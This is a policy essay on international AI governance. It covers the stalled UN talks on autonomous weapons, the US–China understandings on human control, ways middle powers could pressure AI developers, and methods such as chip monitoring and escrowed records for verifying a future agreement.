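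Many governments wanted to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. On 22 October a group of 50 states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarizes a report in the Guardian. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort at the UN arms conference. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

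In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the mandate shrank. His account is unusually detailed but partisan, because he works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday night, the supporters replaced "protocol" with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

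The United States and Russia both resisted a treaty, but they behaved differently. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the US delegation looked for a text everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The same report lists China among the states that said they supported or were open to a new protocol. That is encouraging, and it fits China's wish to be seen as defending the UN. But if China still holds to its five features, it can support a treaty while giving up almost nothing militarily.

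The parties agreed only to more work, and no state has yet accepted a new limit on any weapon. The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028, write an instrument, and recommend whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Thöni's description seems generous, since after three years the group has moved from "elements of an instrument" to "an instrument", and the parties still have not decided whether it will be binding.

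### Votes in the General Assembly

No single state can block a resolution in the General Assembly, so supporters of a treaty have used votes there to show how many states agree with them. Austria introduced the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, according to Atlas of Wars. In April 2024 it held an international conference on the subject in Vienna. Austria is legally neutral, like Switzerland, but on this issue it has campaigned rather than mediated.

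| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Asked the Secretary-General to report on governments' views |
| Autonomous weapons, General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Set up talks in New York for all states |
| Military AI, General Assembly, December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | Affirmed that international law applies and asked for a report |
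| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Asked the CCW to complete its draft with a view to negotiations |

The figures for autonomous weapons come mainly from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In 2026, 163 states supported another resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

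These majorities are large, but the resolutions commit governments to very little. They request reports and meetings, and a government can vote for them while it buys autonomous drones. They also have not brought the United States and China closer. China abstained in 2023, when the United States voted in favor. By 2025 the United States was voting against, alongside Russia.

The New York talks had one practical advantage over the CCW, because governments that had never joined the convention could take part. Their exclusion from the CCW still causes anger. On the last day of the Geneva conference, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair to protest the treatment of non-members, according to Bot Mutiny.

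The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the separate resolutions on military AI, which cover much more than weapons that choose their own targets. An army might use AI to plan supplies, analyze intelligence or recommend targets to an officer, and the CCW talks largely leave these uses out. When the Netherlands presented the 2025 resolution, 63 states had co-sponsored it, according to a UN transcript. The resolution's main new element was three days of informal discussions in Geneva in 2026.

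The Assembly divides differently over nuclear weapons. In 2025 it passed Resolution 80/23 on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. The United States and China were among them, although their presidents had agreed a year before on the most important point, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

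### What the American and Chinese leaders promised each other

Biden and Xi promised in Lima on 16 November 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, and agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently. China had declined to endorse the Seoul text less than ten weeks earlier.

China may have preferred to make the promise to its main nuclear rival instead of to a summit of middle powers. The promise is also narrower, because Biden and Xi mentioned only the nuclear decision itself, while the Seoul endorsers wanted human control over the steps that inform it. If an AI early-warning system mistook a satellite launch for an attack and warned a president that missiles would land in ten minutes, the president could order a strike without either country breaking the Lima promise, because a human would have made the decision. The Seoul wording would at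 least have required people to help assess the alarm.

The second understanding dates from Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. Bessent announced it the next day in a television interview, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes. He said variously that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

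The first promise would cover a drone choosing which of two trucks to attack. Under the other two, a general could approve an offensive and then let thousands of drones pick their own targets. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The US Treasury, which does not command any weapons, made the announcement.

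"Involved" is also vague. The Guardian cited media reports that the US military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If ten officers shared this work equally, each would have 36 seconds per decision. They would count as involved, but they would hardly have time to check whether a building was a barracks or a school.

Neither promise includes a deadline, an exchange of information or a way to check compliance, but they still have some value. A leader who has publicly accepted human control over nuclear use will find it harder to defend an automatic launch system, and military officers can cite the promise when a contractor offers them such a system. The Lima promise seems stronger because it concerns one rare decision that both leaders already wanted to keep for themselves.

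According to Bot Mutiny, the US delegation in Geneva showed its good intentions by mentioning that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons in Shenzhen that week, but it remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. A private understanding between two leaders can therefore weaken the case for rules that protect everyone else.

### What have middle powers obtained?

Middle powers have done most of the drafting and applied much of the pressure. The Netherlands chaired the expert group, Austria took the subject to the General Assembly, and Ireland organized 50 states in support of a timetable. Without this work, there would probably be no detailed draft to debate, and fewer governments would have had to take a public position.

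Their influence on the leaders' promises is much harder to show. The Seoul text came shortly before the Lima meeting, but Washington had already pressed Beijing directly on nuclear weapons, and the drafters in Seoul had used American wording. At most, the summit made human control look less like an American demand. Beijing's position on autonomous weapons may have owed more to the General Assembly votes, because China wants the support of the developing countries that voted for the resolutions.

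Middle powers also disagree. South Korea helped found REAIM, but according to Bot Mutiny's summary, it preferred a non-binding agreement in Geneva, as did Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany. A month earlier, France and Germany had supported Ireland's call for negotiations. They may have wanted a say in the text without promising to accept the result. Countries that fear Russia or North Korea have reason to hesitate before giving up a weapon their enemies are developing.

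Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW to avoid its consensus rule. Governments did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the convention had failed to produce a ban. The United States, China and Russia never joined either treaty. Both treaties stigmatized the weapons, even among some countries that stayed out, but fear of Russia has since led Finland, Poland and the Baltic states to leave the landmine treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons would also lack the three major powers, so it could not oblige the American or Chinese armed forces to change a weapon, reveal how they use AI or report an accident. Compliance would also be harder to verify, because software is harder to detect than mines.

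The expert group's sessions in 2027 and 2028 offer a more modest opportunity. If Bessent described the Shenzhen conversation correctly, both leaders accept that a human must take part in major military actions. Austria or the Netherlands could ask the American and Chinese delegations what taking part means, and could propose a definition under which a named officer approves the target or the area, has enough time and information to refuse, and can stop the attack. Russia could keep that definition out of a consensus text, but it could not prevent Washington and Beijing from using it in their own dialogue.

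## Could other states press the two powers or help verify a deal?

The talks on military AI showed that a good draft does not give middle powers leverage over a state that refuses to sign. Some writers want them to use economic pressure instead, while others want them to prepare to verify a future agreement between the United States and China. Economic pressure looks weak, except where a government sets conditions for selling in its own market. Verification is more promising, but Washington and Beijing have not yet agreed to anything a third country could verify, so for now the work would consist of developing and testing methods.

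### What middle powers could withhold

American and Chinese developers need customers, chips, skilled people and electricity, and other countries supply some of each. Franklin (2026) proposes that middle powers set mandatory rules for every model in their territory, including duties to report incidents. Developers that want customers in those countries would then have to comply, whatever the American and Chinese governments thought.

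Chips are the other main source of pressure. In *The Future’s Not Set*, guywj cites a list Judith Dada published in the Economist that includes ASML (the Dutch maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips), South Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, and British talent. guywj thinks each is fragile alone but that together they could give a coalition a strong negotiating position.

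ASML should be the best case for this theory, since no other company sells such machines. Dylan tested it in *Challenges to Chokepoints* by interviewing former senior American and Dutch officials about their negotiations over export controls. The interviews suggest that ASML by itself gives the Netherlands little leverage. It gives even less over China, because the Dutch have never let ASML sell its most advanced machines there and so can't threaten to stop. ORF Middle East also cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that China had built its own prototype, though it was not yet commercially viable.

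Middle powers could also pool computing power and build frontier models themselves. According to Reed, Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about middle powers, estimates that this would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. Brookings proposes a smaller effort in which countries would pool the capabilities that need scale, keep control over how they use them, and buy from each other in areas such as transport, health care and telecommunications.

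Most of these plans aim to secure access to AI, not to make it safer. The American order that briefly barred foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos in June 2026 shows why, since it came less than two weeks after the company had extended access to institutions in fifteen partner countries. Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, conclude that control of a supply-chain chokepoint is valuable in almost every future. They think it matters most if progress is fast and the best models are far ahead of cheap alternatives.

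A government that uses its leverage for one demand will find it hard to use it for another. If the Netherlands threatens to withhold chipmaking machines until its hospitals get the best American AI models, it can't easily make the same threat over safety tests. Forethought, a research organization, suggests that middle powers should be willing to turn to China if the United States denies them the access they need. That might help them bargain with Washington, but it would make them more dependent on Beijing and less able to press it about safety.

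### When would a coalition hold together?

A simple example shows the incentives. All the figures are illustrative.

Suppose a developer has $100 billion in annual sales, including $3 billion in each of ten countries. The ten agree to exclude its models until it accepts outside safety tests before each release. If they all do so, the developer loses $30 billion in sales and, at a profit of 40 cents on the dollar, $12 billion in profit. Accepting the tests would cost it $4 billion a year, mainly through delays, so it accepts. The threat would also work with four countries, which bring it $4.8 billion in profit, but not with three, which bring it $3.6 billion.

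Suppose also that the tests are worth $3 billion a year to each of the ten countries, because they lower the risk of an accident. A country gets this benefit whether or not it helps enforce the rule. The US government retaliates with tariffs that cost each enforcing country $2 billion a year.

| Countries that enforce the rule | Does the developer accept tests? | Yearly result for a country that enforces | Yearly result for a country that has left |
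|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | +$1 billion | – |
| 4 to 9 | Yes | +$1 billion | +$3 billion |
| 3 | No | –$2 billion | 0 |

When all ten countries enforce the rule, a country that leaves gains $2 billion, because it escapes the tariffs and the developer still accepts the tests. Countries keep gaining by leaving until only four remain. If one of those four left, the tests would end and its own gain would fall from $1 billion to nothing. Four countries could therefore keep enforcing the rule if each knew that the tests would end without it.

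Washington could still break up the group. If it raised the tariffs enough to cost each of the four countries more than $3 billion, enforcing the rule would be worse for them than giving up. Washington could also offer one country special access to American models worth $2 billion, more than the $1 billion that country gains by staying.

Such retaliation is plausible. The Trump administration has threatened a 100 percent tariff on Canadian goods if Canada goes ahead with a trade deal with China, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t fall for the middle-power mirage*. A coalition could compensate members for losses or penalize those that leave. The EU already partly solves this problem, because no member state can grant an exemption from the AI Act as part of a bargain.

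The example favors the coalition in two ways. It leaves out what the ten countries would lose by going without the models, and it assumes the developer is free to comply. If the US government forbade American companies to accept foreign tests, the size of the market would hardly matter.

Pressure works even less well on a Chinese developer that gives its models away. If it earned only $2 billion a year, the same ten countries could put $240 million of its profit at risk, far less than the $4 billion cost of the tests. The countries would have more influence over Chinese companies that sell computing services abroad, or over the Chinese government if it cared about its reputation with them.

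The cost of compliance matters as much as the size of the market. Telling a government that a model has broken into its systems might cost a developer a few million dollars. In the example, the developer makes $1.2 billion in profit from a single country, so that country could demand such a warning on its own.

### What twenty middle powers have put into law

A coalition also needs rules to enforce. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines which rules already exist. It defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction with no frontier developer but some influence over how people use models or what developers must demonstrate. The twenty are the EU, Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan and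 the UAE.

Five researchers searched official sources between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They read the legal texts instead of relying on summaries, and sorted individual provisions into four areas. They recorded a gap only after a complete search found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. The study leaves out military rules, court decisions and most voluntary promises by companies.

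The researchers found 101 relevant documents, including statutes, strategies and draft bills. Twenty of the documents are binding law. Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 percent of all provisions are binding.

| Area | What the researchers found | What binds a model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing large-scale risks | Provisions in 16 jurisdictions; fewer than a quarter require anyone to share the result with a named authority | General duties in the EU and South Korea only |
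| Testing models and checking claims | 136 provisions in 16 jurisdictions; 90 of them involve self-assessment | One provision each in the EU and South Korea |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | 183 provisions, of which 127 prohibit something | Most bans apply to what people do with AI, not to what a model can do |
| Reporting serious incidents | Provisions in ten jurisdictions, with France and Germany also covered by EU law | Little outside the EU, because most duties fall on companies that use AI |

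The study's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to test their models, but its detailed findings also count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as such a duty. The table follows the detailed findings.

Switzerland and Singapore, two of the most likely go-betweens with China, have few rules of their own. Switzerland has provisions only in the third area, and Singapore's detailed testing guides are voluntary. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings.

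The jurisdictions would also struggle to agree on a common demand. On loss of control, official ethics texts in the UAE say AI should not hurt or deceive humans autonomously. The Australian state of New South Wales asks about a kill switch and limits on self-copying, while India wants human approval for critical actions. The EU's Code of Practice tells developers not to proceed if the risk is too high. A model could satisfy one of these rules and break another. Most testing provisions don't specify what a model must do to pass.

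The twenty are not a random sample, and the four areas come partly from EU law, which favours the EU in the results. The study also covers the rules as written, not what companies do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies read ministry guidance as "obey", so some non-binding provisions may be stronger than they look. Japan's guidelines on buying AI for the government, for example, require suppliers to test their systems. A coalition could copy this without passing a law, and Washington would find it harder to object to a government's choice of supplier than to a ban.

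Schwab and colleagues also describe a dispute over whether one market's rules change models elsewhere. Some argue that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and just write fuller documents for Europe. Others argue that the safety measures in the EU's Code apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second view seems more convincing for safety tests, because if a developer finds and fixes a dangerous flaw before a European release, customers elsewhere will normally get the repaired model too.

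### Leicht's critique, and the replies

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that campaigners should stop trying to influence American and Chinese developers from abroad. He says foreign technology rules used to work because officials negotiated them quietly, before politicians paid attention, and that AI is now too prominent for that. If a European rule became a real burden, an American developer would ask its government for help, and European governments fear retaliation. He sees no way the US government would let other countries or the UN decide how American companies develop AI.

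Leicht's sharpest criticism is of a plan by two campaign groups, Conjecture and ControlAI, for middle powers to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). Members would begin with trade restrictions and could end by completely isolating the economy of a country that kept trying to build it. Leicht respects the groups' honesty about what success would take, but says the plan offers "great rewards for defection". The worked example shows why, and the coalition would also have to hold together against much heavier retaliation than the example assumes.

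Leicht also thinks such campaigns backfire, because they let American opponents present AI safety as a European import and ask governments to use scarce leverage on the world's problems instead of their own. His earlier *The Awareness Gap* described a Dutch cut-off of chipmaking machines as a possible "desperation move". He would rather see middle powers protect themselves against misuse, prepare their economies, and build enough strength to be heard later. The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) is similarly pessimistic, arguing that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent and that AI will make this worse.

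Franklin argues nearly the opposite, that Europe's quarrels with Washington give China a reason to take European governments more seriously. If China then accepted some safety measures, Americans who favor caution could argue that it need not hurt competitiveness, and the next US administration might join. Franklin admits that much of this depends on hope. The EU's meetings with China since then have given little sign that China takes European governments more seriously, although some Chinese companies have published the training summaries that EU law requires.

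Two Chatham House articles disagree about whether governments will coordinate before a crisis. In March, Chatham House (2026) argued that the politics of AI make coordination close to impossible, and that states should prepare to act after a crisis. In June, *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (Chatham House, 2026) identified an opportunity for coordination, because companies were willing to cooperate and Mythos had alarmed governments. It suggested building on the existing network of AI safety institutes. Both articles support preparing now.

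Schwab and colleagues accept part of Leicht's case. They don't expect middle powers acting individually to write treaties that bind frontier laboratories, but they think these countries can build the practical systems to support such treaties and close gaps in their own laws first.

Leicht seems right that middle powers can't force the United States or China to slow down. His argument applies less well to rules that protect a country's own systems. A duty to report break-ins, which Australia lacked in the Medicare case, helps the country that imposes it, and companies could comply cheaply. He also wrote before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. If the Commission fines an American developer and Washington retaliates, Europeans will learn how much pressure they can withstand.

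### What would need checking?

Third countries may have more to offer if the two powers reach an agreement. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that outsiders will always struggle to see inside AI systems, and that this can give influence to "swing states" between the United States and China. To gain it, a state needs both powers to believe its reports on systems that neither can fully inspect.

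What it would check depends on the deal. Four subjects recur in proposals for agreements.

| Subject | How to check it | What a third country could do | How a cheat might escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Register chips, follow their sale, visit data centers | Count chips on its own territory and supply inspectors | Hide chips bought before the count began |
| Large training runs | Compare usage reports with power use and records from the chips | Keep sealed records and compare them in a dispute | Split a run between sites or disguise it as ordinary use |
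| Safety tests | Repeat agreed tests on the same version of a model | Run the tests on neutral hardware | Submit a safer version than the one in use |
| Incident reports | Compare them with the records of victims | Hold dated copies of the reports | Never write a report |

The most detailed recent proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, including those for models like DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.

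Under the same draft, anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they could reach the lower threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. A small hidden cluster could therefore quickly break the approval rules, but building a frontier model would take far more hidden chips.

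At first, inspectors would need regular physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices attached to the chips could show whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. The draft relies on intelligence agencies, sales records, power use and whistleblowers to find undeclared chips.

The MIRI plan gives third countries a small role in decisions. According to MIRI's *Summary*, surprise inspections would need unanimous approval from a council made up initially of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. A neutral state could supply inspectors but could not order an inspection.

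Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Belfield (2024) proposes smaller steps in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, beginning with national rules and leading to an international agency. Data centers would report how customers use their chips, auditors would make trial visits, and manufacturers would give each advanced chip a unique number. Belfield thinks AI is in one respect easier to control than nuclear material, because one to three companies dominate many steps in making advanced chips, while the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

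### Inspectors, neutral machines and sealed records

A third country could host an inspectorate, as Austria hosts the International Atomic Energy Agency, and train its staff. American officials would probably rather admit a Brazilian or Swiss engineer to a data center than a Chinese one, and Chinese officials would probably prefer either to an American. But either government could fear that the engineer would pass secrets to its rival, so inspectors would need narrow instructions and no way to copy files.

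Neutral hardware means computers that both sides have examined and neither controls. A developer would load its model, inspectors would run an agreed set of tests, and only the scores would leave the room. Both sides would then watch the inspectors erase the model. This is straightforward for an open-weight model. But the developer of a closed model would risk the theft of its most valuable asset, so it would probably insist on keeping the machine in its own building.

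China might also doubt the neutrality of a Swiss laboratory that used Nvidia chips. The best chips come from American companies, and in July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip it sold to China. For basic safety tests, inspectors could run the same model on American and Chinese chips and compare the results, though small differences would be hard to interpret.

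Escrow is simpler. At the end of a training run, a developer would calculate a digital fingerprint of its records, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. The developer would keep the records and deposit only the code, which by itself reveals nothing useful about the model, with, say, the Swiss government. If a dispute arose two years later, the developer would show the records to inspectors, who would recalculate the code and check whether it matched the deposited one.

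A match would show that nobody had changed the records since the deposit, but the records could still have been false from the start, or the developer could have carried out a second run in secret. To detect either, inspectors would need independent evidence, such as the data center's electricity use. Belfield describes another method, in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be in use for an undeclared training run.

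The same technique could strengthen the US-China incident channel. Whenever Washington or Beijing sent a warning, both could deposit its fingerprint with Singapore. If they later disagreed about the warning's wording or arrival time, they could check the deposit. Singapore would learn nothing about the incident.

### The seismologists who prepared for a test ban

Scientists once built a verification system before there was a treaty to verify. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, on a Swedish proposal, to work out how countries could detect nuclear tests by exchanging earthquake data. Swedish scientists chaired the group throughout. Sweden had good seismologists, no nuclear weapons and no military alliance. The governments told the group to design and test a system, but not to judge whether it would be good enough to verify a ban. Experts from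 rival countries could therefore work together without conceding that their governments ought to stop testing.

The group first had to agree on what each station should measure and how to report it. Thirty-seven countries took part in a trial exchange of basic measurements in 1984. A second large trial in 1991 added full recordings of the ground's movement, which data centers in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington analyzed. A third began in January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. When the treaty opened for signature in 1996, its monitoring system could build on a working prototype.

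The treaty has never entered into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Its monitoring system operates anyway, and it detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Technical work can therefore be useful even if governments never bring the treaty it supports into force.

The seismologists' success with nuclear testing would be hard to repeat with AI. The shock from an underground explosion crosses borders, so a station in Sweden could record a Soviet test without Moscow's permission. Training a model sends out no such signal. Satellite images can show a data center's cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

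The seismologists also knew what they were looking for, but AI is harder to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that it "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that estimates of its abilities are often wrong. Better methods also let developers get more from the same amount of computing, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, so a computing threshold that is safe today may not be safe in two years. The records of a training run could help a competitor, whereas earthquake data had little commercial value. The seismologists' group worked for twenty years, and AI would change greatly in that time.

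The comparison with monitoring stations works best for incidents. When an AI agent breaks into a foreign hospital's computers, it leaves traces there that the hospital can study without asking the country where the model was built. If several victims share what they find, they may be able to identify the model, much as several stations can locate an explosion by combining their readings.

### What could start without a treaty

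An exercise modeled on the 1984 trial could begin with incident reports. Ten or fifteen governments would spend two weeks exchanging made-up reports, using the short form that some of them want to introduce through the UN. Analysts in Singapore, Geneva and Brasília would separately try to identify which reports involved the same model. If they reached different answers, the organizers would know which questions on the form to change. China and the United States could take part without revealing a real incident, and the others could go ahead even if those two refused.

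Switzerland could use its own AI model to practice checking a large training run. In 2025 its public universities released Apertus, an open model trained on a national supercomputer in Lugano. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, this took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, six times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. Swiss officials could give foreign inspectors the electricity records and sealed logs to see whether the inspectors could work out the size of the run. They could also include a false log to see whether the inspectors noticed it. Chinese and American engineers could take part without exposing any company's secrets.

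Countries that host large data centers, such as Malaysia, Norway and the UAE, could count the advanced chips on their territory and ask operators to report very large training runs. They could do this without an agreement with either power, although American and Chinese customers may object. These records would be useful in any later deal, because a developer under inspection at home might try to move its work abroad. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China halted development, developers elsewhere would catch up, probably within a couple of years.

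Safety institutes can already repeat each other's tests on open-weight models. Testing a closed model on neutral hardware would need consent from its developer, and probably from the developer's government. Surprise inspections in the United States or China would need an agreement between the two countries, as would any finding that one of them had broken a commitment.
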